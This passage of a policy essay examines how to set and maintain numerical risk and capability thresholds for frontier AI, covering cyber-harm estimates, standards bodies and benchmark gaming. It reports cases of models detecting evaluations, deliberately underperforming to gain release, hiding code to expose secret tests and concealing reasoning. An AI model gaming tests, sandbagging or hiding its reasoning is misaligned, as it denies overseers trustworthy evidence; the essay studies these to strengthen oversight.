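3. Use it to find the abilities at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would keep the risk below it.
4. Make those abilities the capability thresholds, and rely mainly on them for decisions about development and release.

The case for starting with risk is that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for developers to rationalize accepting a dangerous model and directs safety work to the largest risks. A risk threshold also lets developers choose their safeguards, so it doesn't lock in today's immature methods. But the risks of AI are extremely hard to estimate, and developers have an incentive to produce low estimates. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They think regulators have the most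 legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in a similar indirect way, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

An invented case shows both the method and its weakness. Criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against a certain kind of company. Each success costs the victim $5 million, and 1% of attempts succeed, so the harm is $50 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the harm becomes $150 million:

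added harm = 1,000 × (3% − 1%) × $5 million = $100 million a year

If a regulator set the limit at $50 million of added harm, the success rate could rise by one percentage point, to 2%. The capability threshold would then be the level of ability at which criminals using the model would succeed 2% of the time, and the developer would have to find a test that detects that level.

The weak point is the new success rate, which nobody can observe before release.

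| Success rate with the model | Successful attacks a year | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 15 | $25 million |
| 3% | 30 | $100 million |
| 6% | 60 | $250 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the developer would be within its limit on the lowest and far over it on the others. A standard that sets a risk threshold therefore also has to specify which estimate counts, such as the central one or a cautious upper one. More testing would help, but measuring small probabilities takes large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3%, testers need about 770 attempts with the model and another 770 without it. Even then, they would be measuring attacks on a test network rather than on real targets. Easier attacks could also attract more criminals. If the number of attempts rose to 1,500, the added harm at a 3% success rate would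 be $175 million.

### Expected harm in practice: cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied this method to find minimum thresholds that all developers could share. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the probability of success and by the harm per success, then subtracted the harm without AI. They divided cybercrime into ten types, which together cost about $500 billion a year. That total comes from another study, whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The remaining inputs are largely their own illustrative values. Four of the ten types show the calculation for a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview, on sale to the public:

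| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year due to AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Fraud through business email | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | About 1 | 0.2% | $3 billion | About $7 million |

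All ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year. The paper's reference point is the $1 billion in damage at which California law treats a single incident as catastrophic. The comparison is loose because most of the $67.9 billion comes from a very large number of small crimes.

The result depends little on the abilities that make frontier models worrying. It is $55.9 billion for a model at the level of GPT-5.5 and $49.9 billion for one that never completes the simulated attack. Because even the weaker model is about fifty times the reference, the dollar figure can't show where a threshold for advanced cyber abilities belongs. Infrastructure disruption, which many people fear most, hardly affects the total because the authors assume that the model gives little help to the most sophisticated attackers.

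The figure could be too high because it ignores the use of AI in defence. If defenders cancelled out the entire effect on the simpler crimes, about $18 billion would remain. The figure could also be too low because it counts only extra attempts and leaves the success rate of existing attackers unchanged. If AI also raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing alone would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The 60% success rate for ransomware comes from the simulated network, whereas multiplying estimates for each phase of such an attack gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

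#### Who can use the model

The method multiplies the public figure by a factor for each way of releasing the model, so the estimated harm depends on access as well as ability.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading its parameters | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
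| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Employees only | Under $0.01 billion |

Getting below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. An auditor could test against this target by measuring how often criminals pass the identity checks or get round the filters. But the factors are guesses. The one for employees covers misuse by staff and theft of the model but leaves out agents that attack without being told to, which is a serious omission. A risk model that puts the risk from internal use near zero would not have predicted the intrusion at Hugging Face, which began in an internal evaluation.

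#### The proposed cyber threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on whether a model can complete the 32-step attack, rather than on the dollar figure. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if its success rate were "distinguishable from zero" with a fixed amount of computation and a fixed test set-up. Both conditions matter because models do better when they can process more text, and no limit to this improvement has yet been found. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets. Astra's designation suggests that frontier models have already passed the lowest of these thresholds.

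The proposed statistical rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the specified interval method, a single success is enough to meet it. The proposal does not set the number of attempts, which strongly affects the result. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so a developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would prefer the shorter test. A committee could fix the number of attempts, or require the lower end to exceed a chosen rate. With a rate of 5%, Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 would cross the threshold and GPT-5.5's 2 in 10 would not, because its interval starts at about 3%.

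### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence is too thin to support a quantitative threshold for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that a bad estimate can be corrected against real cases, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Experts can estimate how often such attacks would succeed and how much harm they would do, but there is no record of past attacks to check those estimates against.

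Test scores are also hard to interpret because an attack requires several stages to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of doing the practical work. A model that made the planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance from 0.5% to 1%, the most that help with planning alone could achieve. However, if the person could choose between independent ways of completing a stage, the chance of completing it would be higher than for any single way. Experts disagree about which stages have such alternatives.

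Existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on knowledge. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, and experts about 22%. Evidence on the whole process is much weaker. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a written protocol as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so chance may explain both the rise and the fall. A model may also perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

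Anterola and colleagues therefore specify what a future threshold would need instead of proposing one. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the odds of success at each stage and state their uncertainty. The threshold would be crossed if the overall probability of success rose enough and the increase came from the practical stages. Until such a threshold exists, a standard can still require developers to search for the danger and act on what they find.

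### A rate of progress for automated AI research

Automated AI research harms nobody directly. The worry is that models might speed up the development of their successors so much that safety work can't keep up. Anterola and colleagues saw no way to calculate the harm, so they looked for a trigger that would fit the existing thresholds of all three companies:

*A model causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.*

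The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's phrase "a fifth of the time". It also fits Anthropic's doubling of progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three, since a year at double speed and three months at five times normal speed each yield one extra year of progress. Google DeepMind's "substantially" is vague enough to fit either.

To measure progress, the authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They tested the rule on Mythos Preview:

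- The normal rate comes from two earlier Anthropic models, which scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart. That is 16.4 points a year.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year.
- The ratio is 2.7, so Mythos Preview doesn't reach the threshold of 5.

This was nonetheless more than a doubling. Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused the acceleration, and that it seems likely to lead to more. Since July the company has compared progress with both the expected rate and its fastest earlier period of sustained progress, which makes the threshold harder to cross. To reach the proposed common level, a company would have to gain about 20 points in three months, more than Anthropic's models gained in the 357-day baseline period.

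Outsiders can calculate the rule's result from published scores, but the result can't show that AI caused the acceleration, which might come from buying more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more safety measures whatever its cause. The rule is also backward-looking, because the gains in a new model come from work done before that model could help.

### Who might write the numbers

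California's SB 53 has created a demand for frontier standards by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law doesn't penalise a company for missing a shared minimum, because none exists. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, so the fines may discourage companies from publishing numerical thresholds unless a recognised standard supplies them.

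Several bodies could write capability and risk thresholds. INCITS, which coordinates US input to SC 42, has a frontier project. SC 42 itself has a preliminary work item on safety, a stage ISO uses for subjects that aren't ready for a formal proposal. European standards for general-purpose models are delayed, and the Code of Practice serves in their place until a harmonised standard exists. In September 2026 there were also reports of an industry standards authority.

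| Body | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS | US developers could cite its standard in their SB 53 frameworks | Other countries might not adopt it |
| SC 42 | Its standards are international | National bodies would have to agree on limits that concern few companies |
| CEN and CENELEC | Authorities would presume that a conforming model meets the legal requirements covered | The standards for high-risk systems are already late |
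| Industry authority | Its members would know the models and could act quickly | Companies would be setting their own limits |

According to GovAI, company frameworks have already served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This could become circular if the law requires developers to follow standards and committees take those standards from the developers' frameworks. Dividing the work would reduce the problem. A standards committee could specify the test, including the number of attempts and the amount of computation allowed, and a regulator could decide how much harm is acceptable. European construction rules divide the work on fire safety in much the same way. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review developers' safety arguments for now, and that third parties should eventually govern all frontier developers.

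### The dispute over numerical limits

Critics can fairly say that figures such as $67.9 billion look more reliable than they are, since anyone who wanted a different answer could get one by changing the assumed number of phishing attempts. Defenders of the method reply that a company that calls a risk "acceptable" has also made assumptions, and that nobody can challenge them until the company writes them down. This is a good argument for publishing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a rule that automatically blocks a model at $1 billion. The most defensible part of the cyber proposal is the test on the simulated network, which doesn't require an estimate of harm.

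A single expected value also treats very different dangers as equal. A hundred thousand frauds a year at $10,000 each cost $1 billion, and a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion blackout has the same expected cost. A society may reasonably be more willing to accept the frauds, since it can recover and learn from them. A standard could set separate limits for different severities, as the FDA does for the errors of glucose monitors. Koessler and colleagues report that risk thresholds in other fields usually consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity rather than one average.

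Benefits are harder to handle because a model that helps a criminal find a software flaw also helps the software's owner repair it. A limit on added harm alone could therefore block a model that makes networks safer overall. Subtracting benefits from harms would solve this in principle, but a developer could then justify almost any risk by generously estimating its model's benefits. Reporting the two estimates separately would at least let a regulator compare them.

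Developers also object that a strict limit penalises whichever company adopts it first. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry for this reason, and some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. The objection is a better argument for common thresholds than for having none, but agreeing on a level is difficult. The threshold for AI research is easy to agree on because it fits the wording all three companies already use, so it might not require any of them to act sooner. The cyber threshold would have applied to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's own policy had no equivalent, and a company in that position has more reason to resist it.

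## Keeping numerical thresholds from being gamed or outdated

Even a threshold that every developer accepts can stop being useful. A threshold is *gamed* when companies or models adapt to the test, so that the measured value no longer reflects the property the committee cares about. An *outdated* threshold still measures the right thing, but nearly every product is now on the same side of it, so a buyer or regulator learns very little from the result.

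Gaming of this kind is often called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell found that the more people base decisions on an indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and argues that fixed metrics are prone to both problems. It reports that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass/fail rate and 81% test only for known risks, so developers can easily see what to aim at.

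Test scores can look the same whether a threshold has been gamed or is outdated. Suppose ten AI products for detecting strokes all flag 96 to 98% of blockages on a shared test set, where the minimum is 90%. If they do equally well on new scans, the products have improved and the standards committee could raise the minimum. If their results on new scans range from 75 to 97%, some of them have adapted to the old test set, and a higher minimum would favour the ones that adapted most. A committee should therefore test products on new scans before it changes the minimum.

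### Diesel engines that detected the test

US law limited the emissions from a car's tailpipe and let carmakers choose how to comply. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on laboratory tests. Volkswagen programmed its cars' computers to detect the laboratory equipment and run the engine cleanly while it was connected. On the road the cars emitted up to about 40 times the limit, and the deception lasted nearly seven years.

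Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s, as Coglianese and Nash (2017) describe in *The Law of the Test*. The EPA's test averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. After a truck had spent some time on the open road, its software switched to a setting that saved fuel but polluted more. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, also by Coglianese and Nash, puts the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed in 1998 to pay $83 million.

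The Independent Institute, an American think tank, disputes that the truck makers cheated. It argues that their engines met the EPA's standards on the agency's own tests, using electronic controls the agency had approved. This may partly defend the companies, but it also shows that the rule was flawed, because a clause that limits a product's behaviour in ordinary use needs a way to check that behaviour.

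Banning cheating didn't prevent it either. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), the law already prohibited "defeat devices", yet regulators discovered Volkswagen's only after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road.

Portable analysers had made on-road emissions tests possible since the late 1990s. After the truck settlement, the EPA added a steady-speed laboratory test and a limit that engines must not exceed in use. In 2005 it began measuring emissions on the road with California's regulator and the manufacturers, according to DieselNet, a technical reference service. But the programme covered heavy vehicles, so it didn't catch Volkswagen's cars. DieselNet's *Measurement of Emissions* reports that the EU introduced on-road tests during the 2010s.

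A looser limit that applies on the road can protect people better than a strict one that applies only in a laboratory. On-road testing is less precise than laboratory testing, and when the EU's road test for cars became binding in 2017, it allowed new diesel models to emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80.

### Test answers in the training data

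An AI model can pass a test by learning the answers. If a share *c* of the test cases was in its training data and it gets all of those right, a model that truly succeeds on a share *s* of new cases will score *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*. To reach a threshold *T*, it needs

*c* = (*T* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the threshold is 90% accuracy, a model whose true accuracy is 80% must have seen the answers to half the test questions to pass, but one at 88% needs to have seen only a sixth. Leaked answers therefore make the test least reliable for products just below the threshold, which are the most important ones to identify.

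This can happen without any intention to cheat, as it did with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, the model writes a fix from a description of a fault, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every frontier model the company had checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Developers train models on public code, so the models had probably seen the answers during training.

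The tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found material flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without having seen the answers, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the whole benchmark. A standard with a pass threshold of 90% would then have admitted only models that had seen the answers. OpenAI had reason to worry about this, since its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

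OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests rejected good fixes, while others could pass incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

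OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, because its models compete on them. However, the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A committee that had written either benchmark into a standard would have needed a procedure for removing it quickly.

### Models that recognise an evaluation

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory. A language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to, so a rule against defeat devices that depends on intent wouldn't cover this behaviour.

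In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied OpenAI's o3 model during training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% over one phase of training, even though that phase included no alignment training.

Recognising an evaluation also changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Hobbhahn's company, Apollo Research. The model took more covert actions when the researchers removed reasoning about evaluation from its thoughts, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. The effect was only partial, and Hobbhahn says the researchers don't fully know why.

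Models' ability to tell tests from real use seems to improve with each generation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked whether each was a test. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models had rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The study asked the models directly, so it doesn't measure whether they recognize tests unprompted or act on that recognition.

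A small calculation shows what this could do to a threshold. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 5% of ordinary sessions but in only 0.5% of sessions that it takes for tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The agent would meet a limit of 2% although its rate in real use is 5%.

Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it is being tested, since it may recognise a test without saying so. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, as Forkast reported. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write down its suspicions less often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe the same difficulty in a scenario about falsifying records. Between the end of the training phase they studied and release, o3's misconduct fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%,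 and its reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest or was only writing down less of its reasoning.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested. If a standard's only possible verdicts are "pass" and "fail", a model that games the test passes. The standard should therefore include a verdict of "inconclusive" that doesn't count as conformity, for tests that yield no result.

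### One model with three scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its submissions that revealed the secret tests. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

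| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

If a standard required extra safeguards above 40 hours, whether they applied would depend on how cheating was scored. None of the three scoring rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure understates what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly, and counting it as success rewards cheating.

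The suite was becoming outdated as well as being gamed, because it had few hard tasks left. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals.

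Cheating doesn't always affect scores this much. When Anthropic found more unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the model's best single-agent score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%. A standard should fix the scoring rule in advance and require the score under both rules, so that readers can see whether the choice of rule affects the verdict.

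### How long a threshold lasts

Benchmarks for frontier models can become outdated faster than committees can write standards. ISO standards typically take about three years from proposal to publication, and may not be reviewed again for five years.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

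The FrontierMath scores, which the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026, aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between. Some of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro may also come from copied solutions. Even so, if a committee had set a threshold of 50% on SWE-Bench Pro when the best score was 23.3%, the leading models would have passed it within eight months. The European standard on logging, which contains no such threshold, is forecast to take a year just to get from public enquiry to publication.

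How quickly a threshold becomes outdated depends on its purpose. A minimum performance threshold for stroke software stays useful for longer because it still excludes poor products after the best ones improve. A capability threshold can lose its value quickly, because once every new model passes the test, a regulator can no longer use the result to decide which models need the closest attention.

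### The AI Act's computation threshold

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Such a model is classified as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission and meet extra duties. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

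The amount of computation used to train a model is a proxy for its ability. It has advantages over a benchmark score because a developer can estimate it before training starts, leaked test questions can't distort it, and the model can't lower it by behaving well during testing. But the relationship between computation and ability changes as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated that the computation a language model needs to reach a given ability falls to about a third each year.

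| Year | Computation needed for an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

By 2027 a developer could reach the 2024 level of ability with a twenty-seventh of the training compute set by the threshold. The threshold should fall if legislators wanted to cover any model as able as those of 2024, because it now misses many of them. It should rise if they wanted to cover only the most advanced models of the day, because it covers too many as training budgets grow. One number cannot meet both aims, which is a good reason to keep the Commission's power to designate individual models.

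Developers can also adapt to a threshold on training computation. A company might stop training just below it, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one to get much of the larger model's ability with less computation. Models also perform better when they use more computation to answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that normally takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions each year from 2027, though the legislature has to adopt them. Both routes are quicker than revising an international standard, but neither guarantees that anyone will change the number in time.

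### Remedies and what they cost

No single remedy deals with both gaming and age.

| Remedy | Mainly protects against | Cost or weakness | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test cases that change regularly | Gaming | Experts must keep writing new cases | Authorities choose the speeds and gaps for track tests of automated lane keeping |
| Several measures | Gaming | More good products fail by chance | US airbag tests now use dummies of several sizes |
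| Comparison with a reference system | Age | Someone must maintain the reference and decide when to replace it | AILuminate grades chat systems this way, but its record is short |
| Numbers in an annex that the committee can amend quickly | Age | Less consultation, and less certainty for companies | UN Regulation No. 157 went from 60 to 130 km/h in two years |
| Expiry date or automatic review | Age | A gap if the committee is late | The EU rescaled its energy labels in 2021 |
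| Checks in ordinary use | Gaming | Access to data, and harm before the check | On-road tests exposed Volkswagen |
| Thresholds that trigger scrutiny instead of approval | Both, in part | The regulator has more cases to examine | The AI Act's computation threshold, though it is too early to judge |

Hidden tests lose their secrecy as people use them. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service sends the developer every question. Replacing a large set of stroke scans every year could cost more than a small company's whole testing budget, which is another reason for companies to share a set. For another benchmark, OpenAI has experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. It describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

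The airbag case shows why relying on one measure is risky. The original US test used dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed airbags that inflated with enough force to protect him, and some of them killed children and small adults in minor crashes. However, adding measures makes a good product more likely to fail. A product with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing all five. The committee can compensate with larger samples or slightly lower limits, but it has to plan for this.

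The EU energy label is a good example of a built-in review. So many appliances reached the top classes that the EU added grades up to A+++, which made the label hard to interpret. In 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G and left the top class almost empty. The law now provides for a new scale once the Commission estimates that 30% of the products sold are in class A, or half are in A and B. An AI standard could have a similar rule, such as requiring a review when half of the tested products score above 99%. Because the committee would agree on this condition in advance, starting a review would need no new political agreement.

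An expiry date is riskier for bodies that miss deadlines, as CEN and CENELEC have. If a minimum lapsed before the committee replaced it, products that had failed it could then pass. A safer rule keeps the old minimum in force after the expiry date but withdraws the benefit of meeting it, such as a presumption of conformity, until the committee confirms or replaces the number.

Triggers for scrutiny make a good score less valuable to a company, because no score brings automatic approval, but they also let a company or a model gain by scoring low. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, o3 learned that a high score on a knowledge test would prevent its release. The released version acted against the researchers' intentions in 10.8% of samples, in some of them by deliberately answering badly. Reasoning about evaluation increased during training only when a high score was undesirable.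 Testers therefore have to look for deliberate failure when they apply capability thresholds and for inflated scores when they apply pass thresholds.

Evaluators could also look inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models that recognise tests increasingly affect the results of output-only testing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models they studied. This suggests that the models represent the difference, but not that they behave differently because of it. Outside evaluators would also need developers to give them this access.

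### Rewriting a brittle clause

Suppose a committee wants to limit wrong answers about drug doses from a general-purpose assistant and writes this clause:

*The assistant shall correctly answer at least 95% of the 500 questions in the 2026 edition of the dose benchmark.*

The questions are public, so they will end up in training data. The clause counts a tenfold overdose the same as a harmless rounding error. It has no rule for an assistant that finds the answers online, and it does not require the committee to review the edition or the threshold. The invented version below uses most of the remedies.

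| Part | Revised wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An independent body shall keep 3,000 questions secret and replace a third of them each year. | Training on the test |
| Accuracy | The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound for correct answers shall be above 93%. | Passing by luck |
| Severe errors | No answer shall give ten times the correct dose or more. | Hiding dangerous errors in an average |
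| Scoring | Answers copied from the question bank shall count as wrong. The report shall also give the score with them counted as right. | Disputes about cheating |
| Reference | Pharmacists shall answer the new questions each year. | Mistaking an easier test for a better assistant |
| Ordinary use | Every three months, experts shall grade 1,000 real answers that an assessor has chosen. If accuracy is more than 3 points below the test result, the provider shall investigate and report. | Good behaviour only in tests |
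| Review | The numbers are in an annex. The committee shall review it every two years, or sooner if half of the products score above 99%. | An outdated minimum |

An assistant would need to answer about 93.8% of the questions correctly to meet the accuracy requirement. If it makes no severe errors in 3,000 answers, the assessor can be 95% confident that its severe error rate is below one in a thousand. But an assistant that makes a severe error once in 10,000 answers on average would fail about a quarter of the time, so the committee might allow a second test on new questions.

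With 1,000 real answers, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of 3 points. But real questions may be harder than the test, so the gap leads to an investigation, not an automatic failure. Grading is the main expense. If each answer costs $20 to grade, the provider pays $80,000 a year for each product, which is trivial for a large developer but a serious burden for a small one. The standard could reduce the sample for products with few users. The clause also contains process requirements for replacing the questions, grading the answers and holding the review.

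### Gaming a process requirement

Companies can game process requirements too. They can define the scope of a certificate narrowly, write the risk criteria after seeing the results, or copy last year's assessment with a new date. If a regulator counts completed risk reviews, a company can split one review into five. This is an example of Campbell's law, and it can happen without a language model recognising that it is being tested.

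Gaming a process requirement is harder to expose than gaming a numerical limit. The researcher who tested Volkswagen's cars could compare their emissions with a legal limit and see that they clearly exceeded it. If the law had required only a documented programme for managing emissions, the same measurement would not have shown a breach. Volkswagen could have produced the documents and argued that it was still improving its engines. Similarly, an assessor who suspects that a risk assessment is poor has to argue about its quality with a company that usually knows more about the product.

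Process requirements also become outdated, although less visibly. A list of hazards from 2024 might not mention agents that break out of a test environment, so a company could work through the whole list every year and miss the hazard that now matters most. A company can also keep meeting a requirement to "review the risks at planned intervals" while its reviews become less relevant to the product.

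Some process requirements protect the measurements that performance requirements rely on. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, monitoring the model's internal use and sharing the incidents it found. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to stop writing it, and evaluators lose a source of evidence. A standard could require developers to keep test questions out of the training data, record every exception and disclose any training on the model's reasoning. An assessor can check for leaked questions by asking the model for details of the test that it shouldn't know, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.
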